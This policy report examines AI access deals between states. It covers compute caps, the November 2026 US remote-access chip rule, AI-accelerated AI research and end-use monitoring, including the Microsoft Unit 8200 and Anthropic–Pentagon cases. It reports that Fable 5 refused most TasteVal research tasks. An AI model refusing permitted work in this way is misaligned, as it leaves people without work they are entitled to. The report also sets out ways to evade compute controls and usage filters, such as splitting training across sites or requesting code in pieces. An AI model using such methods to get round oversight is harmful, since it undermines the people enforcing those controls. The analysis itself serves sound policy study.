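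A recipient with a small training cluster could therefore run much of its reinforcement learning on chips that a provider had supplied for inference. The supplied chips would generate the model's attempts at training tasks and send the text to the training cluster. A billion tokens of English take up only about four gigabytes. The cluster would periodically send back updated weights, and sending a 671-gigabyte file at 100 gigabits per second takes under a minute. In 2025 the company Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-2, a model with 32 billion weights, in roughly this way, with contributors' computers around the world generating the attempts. A chip like the H20 would be well suited to this because it is fast at generating text, which takes up the most time.

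Hardware that runs only approved models would prevent the recipient from using it to generate attempts for reinforcement learning, because those attempts have to come from the model being trained. The recipient could still use an approved model to make synthetic data, such as worked solutions and training exercises, because the hardware would process this as ordinary inference. The safeguards that providers use against distillation through an API would help only if someone also monitored the outputs on the recipient's machines.

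Training can also be spread across sites with slow connections. A model with a trillion weights needs a two-byte correction for each weight, or about 2 terabytes in total, which takes 160 seconds to send at 100 gigabits per second. If each training step lasts 10 seconds and the sites exchange corrections after every step, they spend nearly all their time waiting. In 2023 Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced DiLoCo, a method in which each site trains alone for hundreds of steps before it shares its changes. If the same sites exchanged changes every 500 steps, they would calculate for 5,000 seconds and then wait for 160, losing about 3% of their time.

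Public tests of such methods have been much smaller than frontier training. Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights, on a trillion tokens using computers on three continents. That comes to 6 × 10²² operations, less than a hundredth of 10²⁵. The methods may lose efficiency with more sites or larger models. Still, a cap on cluster size looks much weaker than it did when all the chips in a training run had to be in one building.

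### What a fixed number of chips can train

The simplest alternative is to ignore what the chips do and limit how many the recipient gets. The number of days a cluster needs for a training run is

days = operations / (chips × speed × utilisation × 86,400).

A cluster of 10,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations per second and running at 40% utilisation, does 4 × 10¹⁸ operations per second. It reaches 10²⁵ operations in about 29 days and 10²⁶ in about 290 days. The table applies the same speed and utilisation to other numbers of chips.

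| Chips | Time to 10²⁴ | Time to 10²⁵ | Time to 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 750 | 39 days | 386 days | 10.6 years |
| 10,000 | 2.9 days | 29 days | 290 days |
| 500,000 | 1.4 hours | 14 hours | 5.8 days |

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training. He added that public estimates had typically been too high. A country with 10,000 chips could therefore match the number of operations in many frontier training runs in less than ten months, even though that many chips used to look small beside the leading companies' clusters.

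A recipient that used the computing power to train a model anyway would not necessarily get a frontier model. Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capability to better algorithms, which the recipient might not have, but also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Developers also need chips for the many experiments they run before the final training run. A recipient with only enough computing power for one run would have to get it nearly right the first time.

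The limit would therefore have to be fairly low, and it would start to restrict legitimate use. If 10 million people in a country each used 100,000 tokens a day, which is plausible once AI agents do routine office work, the model from the earlier example would need 7.4 × 10²² operations a day. At 10% utilisation, that would take about 8,600 chips. If the links between them were fast enough, the same chips could also complete a training run of 10²⁵ operations in 34 days.

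The provider can therefore easily use the number of chips to tell a few hospitals from a frontier programme, but not to tell a national AI service from a frontier programme. For a national service, the provider would need to know that the chips were actually being used to serve people, and a month of poor service might be the only visible sign that they weren't.

### The American rule of November 2026

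The US government has now set a limit of this kind for Chinese companies. They couldn't import the most advanced American chips but could rent them in other countries. The Commerce Department had advised that remote use was not an export, and that advice covered rented computing power, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. On 19 November 2026, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put a rule into effect that closes much of this gap.

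Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if they know that it will supply "significant" computing power to certain companies. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that these are companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, which includes China. A licence is also necessary if a data centre already has the chips and later starts to supply that much computing power to such companies.

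The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. A chip that does 10¹⁵ operations per second on 16-bit numbers has a TPP of 16,000, so 750 of these chips reach the threshold. BIS counts data centres together if they share resources and balance workloads over a network, which makes it harder to avoid the rule by spreading a training run across sites.

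A customer with 750 chips, just under the threshold, could reach 10²⁴ operations in 39 days. The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues would ban training above that level. Reaching 10²⁶ would take too long to be useful, so the rule keeps a single data centre from supporting a frontier training run. A company could still rent from several unconnected data centres.

According to the summary in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the rule is meant to undermine covered companies' ability to train advanced models on American chips. But its threshold is an amount of computing power, whether or not that power is used for training. The summary exempts only commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products in online shops, and not large language models run for customers. At 10% utilisation, 750 chips could serve about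 900,000 of the heavy users in the national example, so a popular Chinese model could exceed the threshold through inference alone.

The exemption for recommender systems shows how hard it is to regulate by workload. Recommenders can run on the same chips as language models, so someone has to confirm that a customer is really running a recommender. According to the summary, data centres must investigate their customers, particularly who owns them directly or indirectly, but this identifies the customer without establishing what it runs.

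The rule also extends licensing to chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because BIS sees a higher risk that those chips will end up elsewhere. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if they file monthly reports, according to *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). An American company can thus build a data centre in Malaysia and serve Malaysian hospitals from it more easily than a Malaysian company can buy the same chips. This resembles an access deal in which the recipient gets the service while the provider's side keeps the hardware.

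### Early effects of the rule

Suppliers reacted before any licence deadline arrived. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an article from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, cites a report that Nvidia told manufacturers to stop sending AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries. Data centre operators with Chinese tenants were reportedly trying to sell their chips, and banks had put related loans on hold. SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of delayed or cancelled AI cloud business, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). The Business Times notes that the hourly price of renting Nvidia's B300 chip has dropped from $7.72 at the end of October to $7.19. This 7% fall is consistent with a loss of Chinese demand but could have other causes.

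The effects on Chinese models are still forecasts. Moonshot's warning about slower releases assumes that it loses all its overseas computing power. Data centres that already served Chinese companies have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or, in the rule's words, "face future export restrictions". Some of that computing power may therefore still be available, and the government could grant licences for part of it. If Moonshot's releases did slow, the delay would help measure how much it depended on rented chips for training.

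AIAIAI.FYI reports that SemiAnalysis thinks Chinese developers may respond by training at home and running their models overseas. This fits the technical differences, since inference, unlike training, doesn't need thousands of connected chips. A developer could rent fewer than 750 chips in each of many places, but BIS would count them together if the developer balanced traffic between them. If developers divide the work this way, the rule will have produced something like inference-only supply without special hardware. But using overseas chips for inference would also free the developers' domestic chips for training, which would help them build the next model.

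The rule has gaps unrelated to workloads. Nanos and colleagues point out that a Chinese company is still allowed to build a data centre inside the United States and use it from abroad. They also estimate that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China. Assuming 1.5 kilowatts per chip, including its share of cooling and networking, that is about a million chips, a hundred times as many as in the example cluster. They infer part of this from trade statistics, in which the value of servers China records importing from Taiwan is 75 times what Taiwan records exporting to China. They acknowledge that some mismatch is normal and that the figures include ordinary servers, but the average price in some of this trade is about $400,000 a unit, which they think only AI servers could explain.

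### Supplying partners with less than the frontier

The November rule restricts computing power, while CNAS's *Global Compute and National Security* (2025) recommends that the United States supply more of it. CNAS would keep frontier training in the United States and its closest allies and provide partners elsewhere with "subfrontier levels of compute". It would also help those partners get useful applications, so that they feel less need for their own frontier-scale clusters. Its reasons are both commercial and strategic, since countries that can't buy American chips may buy Chinese ones instead.

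If the leading countries kept much more computing power than their partners, they could let partners train whatever they liked and would not need to distinguish training from inference. A university could train a model for its own language, and a ministry could fine-tune one without asking for approval. For most recipients, this would be a better offer than chips restricted to running models.

But "subfrontier" is a relative term, and the amount of computing power can be very large. CNAS supports continued partnership with the United Arab Emirates, whose 2025 agreement with the United States includes plans to import 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year. At the speed and utilisation in the table, one year's imports could perform 10²⁶ operations in six days. CNAS wants safeguards to ensure that the Gulf states don't overtake the United States in computing power. Such safeguards could preserve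 the American lead and still leave a partner able to train a model as capable as many released in 2026. The proposal therefore suits a provider that wants to stay ahead better than one that wants to keep a dangerous capability from spreading.

A fixed limit would also weaken with time. CNAS cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability halves every eight months. At that rate, in 27 months 10²⁵ operations would achieve what takes 10²⁶ today. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) later estimated that the compute needed falls to about a sixth each year, which would shorten this to 15 months. To hold capability constant at that faster rate, a provider would have to cut the permitted computing power to a sixth every year, even as the recipient's hospitals and offices found more uses for it. The provider would also have to take back or switch off chips it had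 already delivered.

Partners have reason to doubt that an offer of computing power will last. In July 2025 CNAS, a US think tank, recommended drawing Brazil closer through a tailored agreement between governments. Sixteen months later, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added Brazil to its list of countries that need a licence for AI chips.

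## How access speeds up the recipient's own AI research

Even with limits on chips and copying, an access deal can strengthen the recipient's AI programme, because engineers at a state laboratory can use the provider's model to work faster. They might have it write the code that spreads a training run over a thousand chips, find out why a run crashed, or suggest which ideas to test next. When access ends, they keep the code, the results and any better model they built, even if they never trained on the provider's outputs.

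### What models do in AI laboratories

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the median member of the company's research organisation used more than $600 of inference a day at API prices. AI agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, they had run for less time than people worked. These running times include failed attempts, so they are a weak measure of how much useful work the agents did.

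In January, the researchers mostly used agents to write code. By August, they were also using them heavily for technical help and to monitor training runs, but hardly at all for high-level planning. People still had to intervene at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours, so a recipient would still need competent engineers. It might gain most from technical help, since few people outside the leading companies know how to rescue a large training run that has gone wrong. One OpenAI team stopped holding office hours for such problems because researchers now ask agents.

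Models can also write kernels, the small programs that carry out a model's arithmetic on a chip. Better kernels get more work out of the same hardware, which helps a laboratory that can't buy more. But on KernelBench, a test of this skill, scaling01 rated Kimi K3 as equal to Fable 5 at the frontier. Anyone can download Kimi K3, so letting a recipient write kernels with a closed model gives it little extra capability.

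### How well models choose experiments

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) uses eight AI research tasks to measure a scarcer skill: designing experiments and drawing the right conclusions from them. The model under test describes an experiment in words. A separate coding agent, Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it on a single H100 chip and reports the result, and the model then designs the next experiment. A run ends after 40 hours of chip time or 120 hours overall. Because every model works with the same coding agent, the scores mostly reflect the choice of experiments.

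Jaffe and Sherburn keep the tasks secret, but they published a similar one that they didn't use. That task is to select the best 500 million tokens of training data from a pool of about 5 billion, taken from raw web pages in nine languages including Basque and Zulu.

The human baseline came from 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind. At least two of them attempted each task with the same coding agent and budget, and the best attempt became the baseline. If that attempt needed 20 hours of chip time to reach a given score and a model needed 10, the model's compute multiplier is 2.

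| Who designed the experiments | Compute multiplier | Final result relative to the best expert |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 2.30 | 1.14 |
| Fable 5.1 | 1.72 | 1.09 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 | 1.13 |
| Best expert on each task | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| GLM-5.3 (open-weight) | 0.59 | 0.89 |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | 0.45 | 0.89 |

Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert attempts (95% confidence interval: 1.15 to 4.37). An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

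GLM-5.3 is the more useful comparison for an access deal because the recipient could have had it for free. Opus 5.5 was 3.9 times as efficient as GLM-5.3, but its final results were only 28% better. A laboratory with spare time and chips could achieve most of what Opus 5.5 did by using the free model.

The multiplier of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025. At that rate, a model six months behind the frontier has a quarter of the best model's efficiency, though uncertainty in the doubling time gives a range of 9% to 44%. If economic value doubles yearly, as in the earlier example, the older model still delivers 71% of the best model's value. So sharing an older model may withhold more of the research help than of the ordinary usefulness, which is what a provider wants. This advantage shrinks if the recipient has plenty of compute, because final results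 have doubled only every 14.6 months. On that trend, the older model would still achieve about 75% of the best model's result.

TasteVal's tasks are tidier than real research because they have clear scores and quick feedback, and each fits on one chip. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although with so few tasks the drop was not statistically significant. Models were also worse than the experts at telling a real improvement from noise. None of the 540 classified model submissions contained a newly invented component, but neither did the experts' submissions.

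The benchmark also leaves out the choice of which problems are worth solving. This choice is hard to score because researchers disagree about it. Anthropic built a test from 92 pairs of AI safety proposals and estimates that human researchers would agree with the test's answer key only 77% of the time.

### Why the early productivity trials are out of date

Trials of the first coding assistants found large productivity gains. *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026) reports that developers using GitHub Copilot were 55.8% more productive at writing a simple web server in one trial, and completed 26% more tasks across three field experiments with 4,867 developers.

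METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that experienced open-source developers took 19% longer to finish tasks when they were allowed to use AI. Sixteen developers listed tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly allowed or forbade AI on each one. The result is now out of date because it describes the tools of February to June 2025.

METR (2026) tried to update the first trial's result with a second trial, which began in August 2025 and covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten developers from the first trial now took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new developers took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR thinks both figures probably understate the time saved. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI, and others refused to take part.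 One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. METR concluded that the trial no longer gave a reliable answer and began redesigning it.

Researchers now rely mostly on two other kinds of evidence. One is data on what developers ship. The review *Vibe Coding* (2026) describes data from the company Faros AI on 22,000 developers up to May 2026. Individual developers kept their gains, but code review time and bugs per developer grew several times faster than the gains did. These problems may affect a research laboratory less than a software company, because a laboratory can throw away most of its code after one use.

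The other kind of evidence comes from inside the AI companies, though staff surveys are a weak form of it. In May, METR (2026) found that one such survey in an Anthropic risk report provided little information, partly because people are bad at estimating how much AI speeds up their own work. METR then sent its own staff to Anthropic for eleven weeks and published the findings in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

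METR found that Anthropic's scores on the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, which would mean that AI alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast. Including other developers' models lowers the overall figure to 1.4. Lorica (2026) also points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Anthropic's public estimate in August was "not yet by a factor of 2", according to Brinsa (2026) in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*.

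Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it "could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic evidently thinks a rival could learn something valuable from how the company works, even without access to its models. A recipient with an API account gets the model without that knowledge, so the model would probably speed up the recipient's research less than it speeds up Anthropic's.

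### From faster tasks to faster research

Research speeds up less than the tasks within it, because some of the work doesn't get faster. If a share s of the work runs k times as fast and the rest runs at the old speed, research as a whole runs

1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

times as fast. Suppose a model makes 60% of a laboratory's work five times as fast. The work then takes 0.4 + 0.6/5 = 0.52 of the old time, so research runs 1.9 times as fast. A step that would have taken twelve months takes a little over six, and the research acceleration is almost six months.

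| Share of work that speeds up | Twice as fast | 5 times as fast | 20 times as fast | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 60% | 1.4 | 1.9 | 2.3 | 2.5 |
| 90% | 1.8 | 3.6 | 6.9 | 10 |

Once the model is fairly fast, the share matters much more than the speed. This helps explain a disagreement about how much more productive staff must be to double overall progress. Anthropic's staff thought Mythos Preview had made them about four times as productive, and Anthropic estimated that a doubling would take roughly ten times that gain, or a factor of 40. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research guesses that a factor of about 5 would be enough. In the formula, a doubling requires s to be 51% if k is 40 and 62.5% if k is 5, so the whole dispute could come from a difference of about 11 percentage points in the share, which nobody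 has measured that precisely.

The formula assumes that researchers keep doing the same mix of work. In practice, they do more of the work that now takes less time. The formula leaves out both the progress this adds and the extra time they spend checking the additional code. Thomas Kwa of METR, using a similar model, argues that if work other than coding is a strict bottleneck, faster coding cannot raise a team's output past a fixed limit.

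### Waiting for chips

For a recipient with few chips, the bottleneck in AI research is likely to be running experiments. Most of the compute AI companies buy goes to experiments, according to Epoch AI, and OpenAI expects compute to matter more as other obstacles shrink.

A hypothetical state laboratory has 800 chips and 20 engineers. Each engineer takes two weeks to prepare an experiment, so they prepare ten a week. Each experiment uses 80 chips for a week, so the cluster can also run ten a week. If an API account lets the engineers prepare experiments five times as fast, they will have 50 ready each week, but the cluster can still run only ten.

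The model can still help by making better use of those ten places. TasteVal measures this skill, which is why a high compute multiplier should worry a provider more than fast coding does. If Opus 5.5's advantage over the best experts carried over to this laboratory, the laboratory would finish the same research on the same chips in less than half the time. The gain could be larger, because the laboratory's staff are probably less skilled than the best of Jaffe and Sherburn's experts. However, larger experiments may not behave like those on one chip.

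A model that can predict an experiment's result also saves chips, because the laboratory doesn't need to run the experiment. Jaffe and Sherburn had models predict the scores of 1,173 experiments. The best models closed about half the gap between the error of a naive guess and the lowest error that random variation allows. If the current trend continues, models would close 90% of the gap by late 2030.

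API access also gives the recipient some compute, because the agents run on the provider's chips and leave all of the recipient's own chips free for experiments. A provider that offers both chips and access to a frontier model should therefore allow fewer chips than if it offered chips alone.

### Whether followers or leaders gain more

CNAS warns that Chinese developers are gaining from American models just as AI-assisted engineering may start to speed up AI development. MiniMax already claims that its M2.7 model helped with its own training.

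Followers probably gain more from access than leaders do. A follower mostly has to reproduce what others have done, and models are good at that. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a benchmark that tests whether models can reproduce published research results. Models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had saturated the benchmark fifteen months later. Leaders have more need to invent something new, which no model did in TasteVal. Followers were quick even with weaker tools. Epoch AI recounts that academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. The field experiments with coding assistants also found larger gains for less experienced developers.

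Epoch AI nevertheless thinks that AI assistance could widen the gap, because leading companies can run more copies of the best models on their own research. They also get those models first. According to scaling01, Anthropic's staff could use Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, although perhaps not in its final version. The public got a model of that class on 9 June, three and a half months later. If experimental efficiency doubles every three months, that head start would make the company's experiments slightly more than twice as efficient. In April, Epoch AI described the effect as perhaps noticeable but not game-changing, and METR's November findings suggest that it has since grown.

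The measured trends are inconclusive. scaling01 found that Anthropic gained 25 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, compared with 16 for Z.ai and 14 for Moonshot. But Chinese developers have improved faster than American ones on the Artificial Analysis index since the autumn of 2025. Distillation, the choice of benchmarks, or scaling01's selection of the two fastest Chinese companies could explain that.

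Both sides could be right about the gap between the two developers, but what matters for an access deal is when the recipient reaches a dangerous level. Suppose that level is 24 months of unaided work away. If access makes the recipient 1.4 times as fast, it gets there in about 17 months, seven months early, even if the leader is moving 1.9 times as fast and pulling further ahead. If a treaty has halted frontier development, the leader gains nothing from its better models, and only the recipient speeds up.

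### Whether a provider can forbid AI research

Developers already treat the ability to automate AI research as a possible danger. Anthropic has an early-warning threshold for it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considered it plausible that the company's models had crossed that threshold by 15 July, but agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. An access deal could forbid AI research, but enforcing that would be difficult.

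The example task from TasteVal shows why AI research is hard to tell apart from ordinary work. Choosing web pages to train a model in Basque and Zulu tests frontier research skill, but a ministry would do the same to get a model that works in its country's language. Most AI research looks even more ordinary, because engineers spend their days fixing data pipelines and reading error logs, as they would at a bank. A filter could look for code that coordinates thousands of chips, which a hospital never needs. But engineers could ask for the pieces separately, or develop the code on eight chips and scale it up themselves.

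Existing rules mostly don't address the use of AI models to speed up AI research. The White House memorandum NSTM-4 and the proposed Deterring American AI Model Theft Act target the extraction of a model's capabilities, so they wouldn't cover an engineer who uses a paid account to debug training code. Developers' terms of service come closer. OpenAI and Anthropic have long barred customers from using their models' outputs to develop competing models, and those outputs include any training code the models write. Such a clause gives a provider grounds to close an account once it knows what the account is for, but doesn't help the provider detect that use.

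Some models have refused AI research tasks. Jaffe and Sherburn left Fable 5 out of their test because it refused so often on most of the tasks. The newer Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 refused only one of the eight tasks and did the rest. The refusals may have little to do with AI research as such, since the tasks include defending models against adversarial prompts, which a filter for other kinds of misuse could easily block.

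A limit on total use might work better than a limit on subjects, at least in a small deal. The forty hospitals in the earlier example use 20 million tokens a day, which would cost $200 at $10 per million. OpenAI's median researcher alone uses more than three times as much. If the provider set the ministry's allowance just above what the hospitals need, a laboratory could not do much with the remainder. A laboratory would be much easier to hide in the national service described earlier, whose ten million users would spend $10 million a day at the same price. A thousand researchers spending $600 a day each would add only 6%.

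Even an effective ban would not stop the research, because engineers could switch to an open-weight model. Something similar happened at OpenAI in August, when it restricted work on its Astra models for security reasons. The chips allocated to training and experiments on those models fell by 59% in a week, but researchers offset about 85% of the drop by moving chips to work on other models. By TasteVal's measure, a laboratory that replaced Opus 5.5 with GLM-5.3 would need about four times as much chip time to reach the same result. That would be a serious setback for a laboratory with few chips, but a smaller one for a state with many.

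## Use restrictions and end-use checks on AI sold to foreign governments

A provider can attach many conditions to access, such as a ban on AI research. Unlike a buyer given a weaker model or a limited number of chips, a buyer under these conditions gets the full capability and promises not to use it in certain ways, for example to spy on a whole population. The provider then has to check whether the government is keeping its promise, often in work that the government treats as secret.

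### Six steps from a rule to a penalty

Sellers control buyers' use of a product through a series of six steps. Arms exporters use all six, and AI companies use most of them.

| Step | What happens | Who can see a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited-use list | The contract names the forbidden uses | Nobody yet, since the list only defines a breach |
| Buyer identification | The provider confirms who the customer is | The provider, if it notices a false name or a middleman |
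| Government assurance | The buyer's government promises in writing to respect the list | The buyer |
| Monitoring | Software or staff watch how the customer uses the product | The provider, if it runs the model and the contract lets it look |
| Inspection | An official visits the site, or an auditor examines records | The inspector, as far as the buyer gives access |
| Suspension | The provider stops the service or refuses further sales | Nobody new, and the buyer may carry on with another supplier |

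The wording of the list can determine whether a use counts as a violation. *U.S. Arms Transfers* (2025), a Government Accountability Office audit for Congress, describes an aircraft that a foreign partner may have used for unauthorised purposes. The State Department decided that this was not a violation because the sales agreement hadn't clearly defined the limits on the aircraft's use. A clause that allows "any lawful use" would be weaker still in a sale to a foreign government, which can change its own law.

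A written assurance gives the seller grounds to act on a breach, though it doesn't reveal one. American law bars further arms sales to a partner that has substantially violated its agreement. The conditions on AI mostly come from companies' usage policies and aren't backed by a similar law, though an access deal could put them in a treaty.

### How American officials check exported weapons and chips

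Three American programmes monitor exports after a sale. The State Department's Blue Lantern programme covers arms that companies sell abroad under licence, and the Defense Department's Golden Sentry covers arms that the government sells or gives to partners. The Commerce Department checks dual-use goods, which have civilian and military uses and include AI chips.

| Programme | What officials check | Recent figures |
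|---|---|---|
| Blue Lantern | Whether the buyer and the order are genuine, and how the buyer stores and uses the arms | Over 390 checks begun in 82 countries in fiscal 2025; over 350 closed, 27% of them unfavourable; 55 refusals to cooperate |
| Golden Sentry | Serial numbers, seals and storage | 158 possible violations on file in February 2025, 53 of them still open |
| Commerce end-use checks | The buyer before a licence, or the goods after delivery | 1,840 checks in 73 countries in fiscal 2025: 54 before a licence and 1,786 after shipment |

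The Blue Lantern figures come from a summary by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. The State Department uses a watch list of about 295,000 names to help choose which transactions to check, and it also counts a case as unfavourable if it can't confirm an order or find a secure storeroom. The figures therefore don't show that buyers misuse a quarter of American arms exports. The unfavourable rate was more than a third a year earlier, and the fall could reflect a different choice of cases as easily as better behaviour.

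Refusals to cooperate rose from 32 to 55 in the same year and were the most common cause of an unfavourable finding. If a buyer refuses, the State Department can deny the export licence or put the buyer on the watch list without proving misuse. This is probably the programme's most useful idea for AI, where misuse is much harder to prove.

Under Golden Sentry, officers at American embassies make at least one routine check each quarter, usually while visiting a base for another reason. One officer noticed markings on American vehicles suggesting that the partner had passed the vehicles to an unauthorised unit. Once a year, officers also count the most sensitive weapons by serial number and inspect their storage sites. One officer told GAO that he always looks at the seals on missile containers and examines the missile for tampering if a seal is broken.

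These counts become unreliable in wartime. The Pentagon's inspector general found that in November 2024 the department had records for only 44% of the specially monitored weapons in Israel, down from 69% before the war in Gaza (Noury, 2025). Officials also couldn't track 42 deliveries containing more than four million munitions, because Israeli forces were already using much of the equipment.

Finding a breach doesn't guarantee a response either. According to GAO, the responsible State Department official never investigated one incident, even though the file showed that an adversary had obtained an American anti-tank missile and included the missile's serial number. The department has reported three violations to Congress since 2019. GAO examined 12 incidents, each with a different foreign partner, and found that American officials had approved at least $46 billion in new arms sales to those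 partners during the investigations.

### What an inspector can count

A missile or a chip has a serial number and can only be in one place, so an inspector can check for missing chips without knowing what any of them has calculated. If a contract requires 10,000 chips in a data centre and the inspector finds 9,400, 600 are missing.

Even this works only if the inspector knows where the servers are, and an exporter may not disclose the address. The *Annual Report to Congress* from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security describes an indictment from March 2026. Prosecutors accuse three people, including a co-founder of the American server maker Super Micro, of conspiring to send $2.5 billion of servers to China through front companies in Southeast Asia.

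Inventory checks show whether a buyer has lost, resold or hidden something, but much less about how it uses equipment it is entitled to have. A buyer can account for every helicopter and still fly them on missions that the agreement forbids. GAO concluded in 2022 that the Golden Sentry checks were not designed to detect this kind of breach.

Most conditions on AI concern what it is used for. A provider that runs the model can count requests, tokens, accounts and hours of use, but it can't tell from these counts what the answers are for. A court interpreter, a detective with a warrant and an agency that records an entire population may all ask a model to translate a phone call. The agency differs from the detective in how many people it records and on what legal basis, and neither appears in any single request. Inspectors can also check that a missile is still in its storeroom, but they can't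 check a past request unless somebody logged it.

### How Microsoft learned of surveillance on its own servers

Microsoft's terms of service forbid customers from using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians, and these terms apply to Israel's defence ministry. After press reports and complaints from its staff about the war in Gaza, Microsoft (2025) announced in May that it had found no evidence of a breach. The company and an outside firm had interviewed dozens of employees and read documents. Microsoft acknowledged that it couldn't see how customers used software on their own servers, or what the ministry did on other companies' clouds.

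The data that later caused the scandal was on Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands. Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, had reportedly used Microsoft's Azure cloud since 2022 to store intercepted phone calls between Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank. *Microsoft's Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech's Intermediary Role* (Berger, 2025) cites Guardian reporting that the servers held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data by July 2025. Intelligence sources told journalists that the unit lacked the infrastructure to store so many calls itself.

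The Guardian published these findings on 6 August, after a joint investigation with the Israeli outlet +972 Magazine. Nine days later Microsoft announced a second review, by the law firm Covington & Burling. The reviewers searched Microsoft's business records, such as financial statements, internal documents and emails, but didn't open any of the ministry's files. They found evidence that supported parts of the Guardian's account, including the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. On 25 September Microsoft disabled the ministry subscriptions concerned, including some AI services.

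Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, thanked the newspaper in a message to staff, *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*. He wrote that its sources outside the company had information that Microsoft "could not access in light of our customer privacy commitments".

Microsoft presumably had the storage bills during its first review too. But a bill shows only how much data a customer stores, and a ministry could be storing satellite images or payroll records. The figures became evidence only after outsiders explained what the files contained. Business records could therefore confirm a specific accusation, but they hadn't led Microsoft to the breach.

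The suspension seems to have done the unit little harm. The unit appears to have moved the data out of the Netherlands within days of the Guardian's article, and intelligence sources said it planned to use Amazon's cloud, according to Guardian reporting excerpted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Israeli officials said they had backed up the data before the cut-off and military operations were unharmed, though they would have had reason to say so even if it were untrue. Microsoft wouldn't explain how it would stop the military from shifting the work to one of the military's hundreds of other Azure subscriptions, according to an Associated Press story in SecurityWeek. JNS reported in 2026 that some of Israel's defence systems had since moved to Amazon and Google.

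Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* lists five changes, including closer review of national-security contracts before signing and a channel for employees to report concerns anonymously. Neither of these would let the company read what a government stores. The reporting channel may help most, since the Unit 8200 programme became public because people who knew about it talked.

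### The Pentagon's refusal of limits

Israel's defence ministry had at least formally accepted Microsoft's limits. The US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, rejected two of Anthropic's.

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude models in 2024. From March 2025 the defence department used Claude Gov, a version for national-security customers. Its usage policy was looser than the commercial one and allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but it forbade mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons act without human control. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes these limits as "purely contractual". Anthropic couldn't enforce them technically or directly see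 how the department used the model.

In the autumn of 2025, the department told Anthropic to remove every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that existing surveillance law did not account for what AI makes possible.

On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to serve the department without restrictions. If it refused, he said, the department would label the company a supply chain risk, or might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that defence contractors could no longer do business with the company. After a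 formal finding on 3 March, the department gave its offices up to 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had relied on two different laws. The California court ruled largely in the company's favour on 27 August. It found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, denied it a fair process, and violated the procurement law behind one of the designations. By then, the government had largely abandoned its argument that Anthropic might have a back door into deployed models. The court added that the department was free to choose another supplier.

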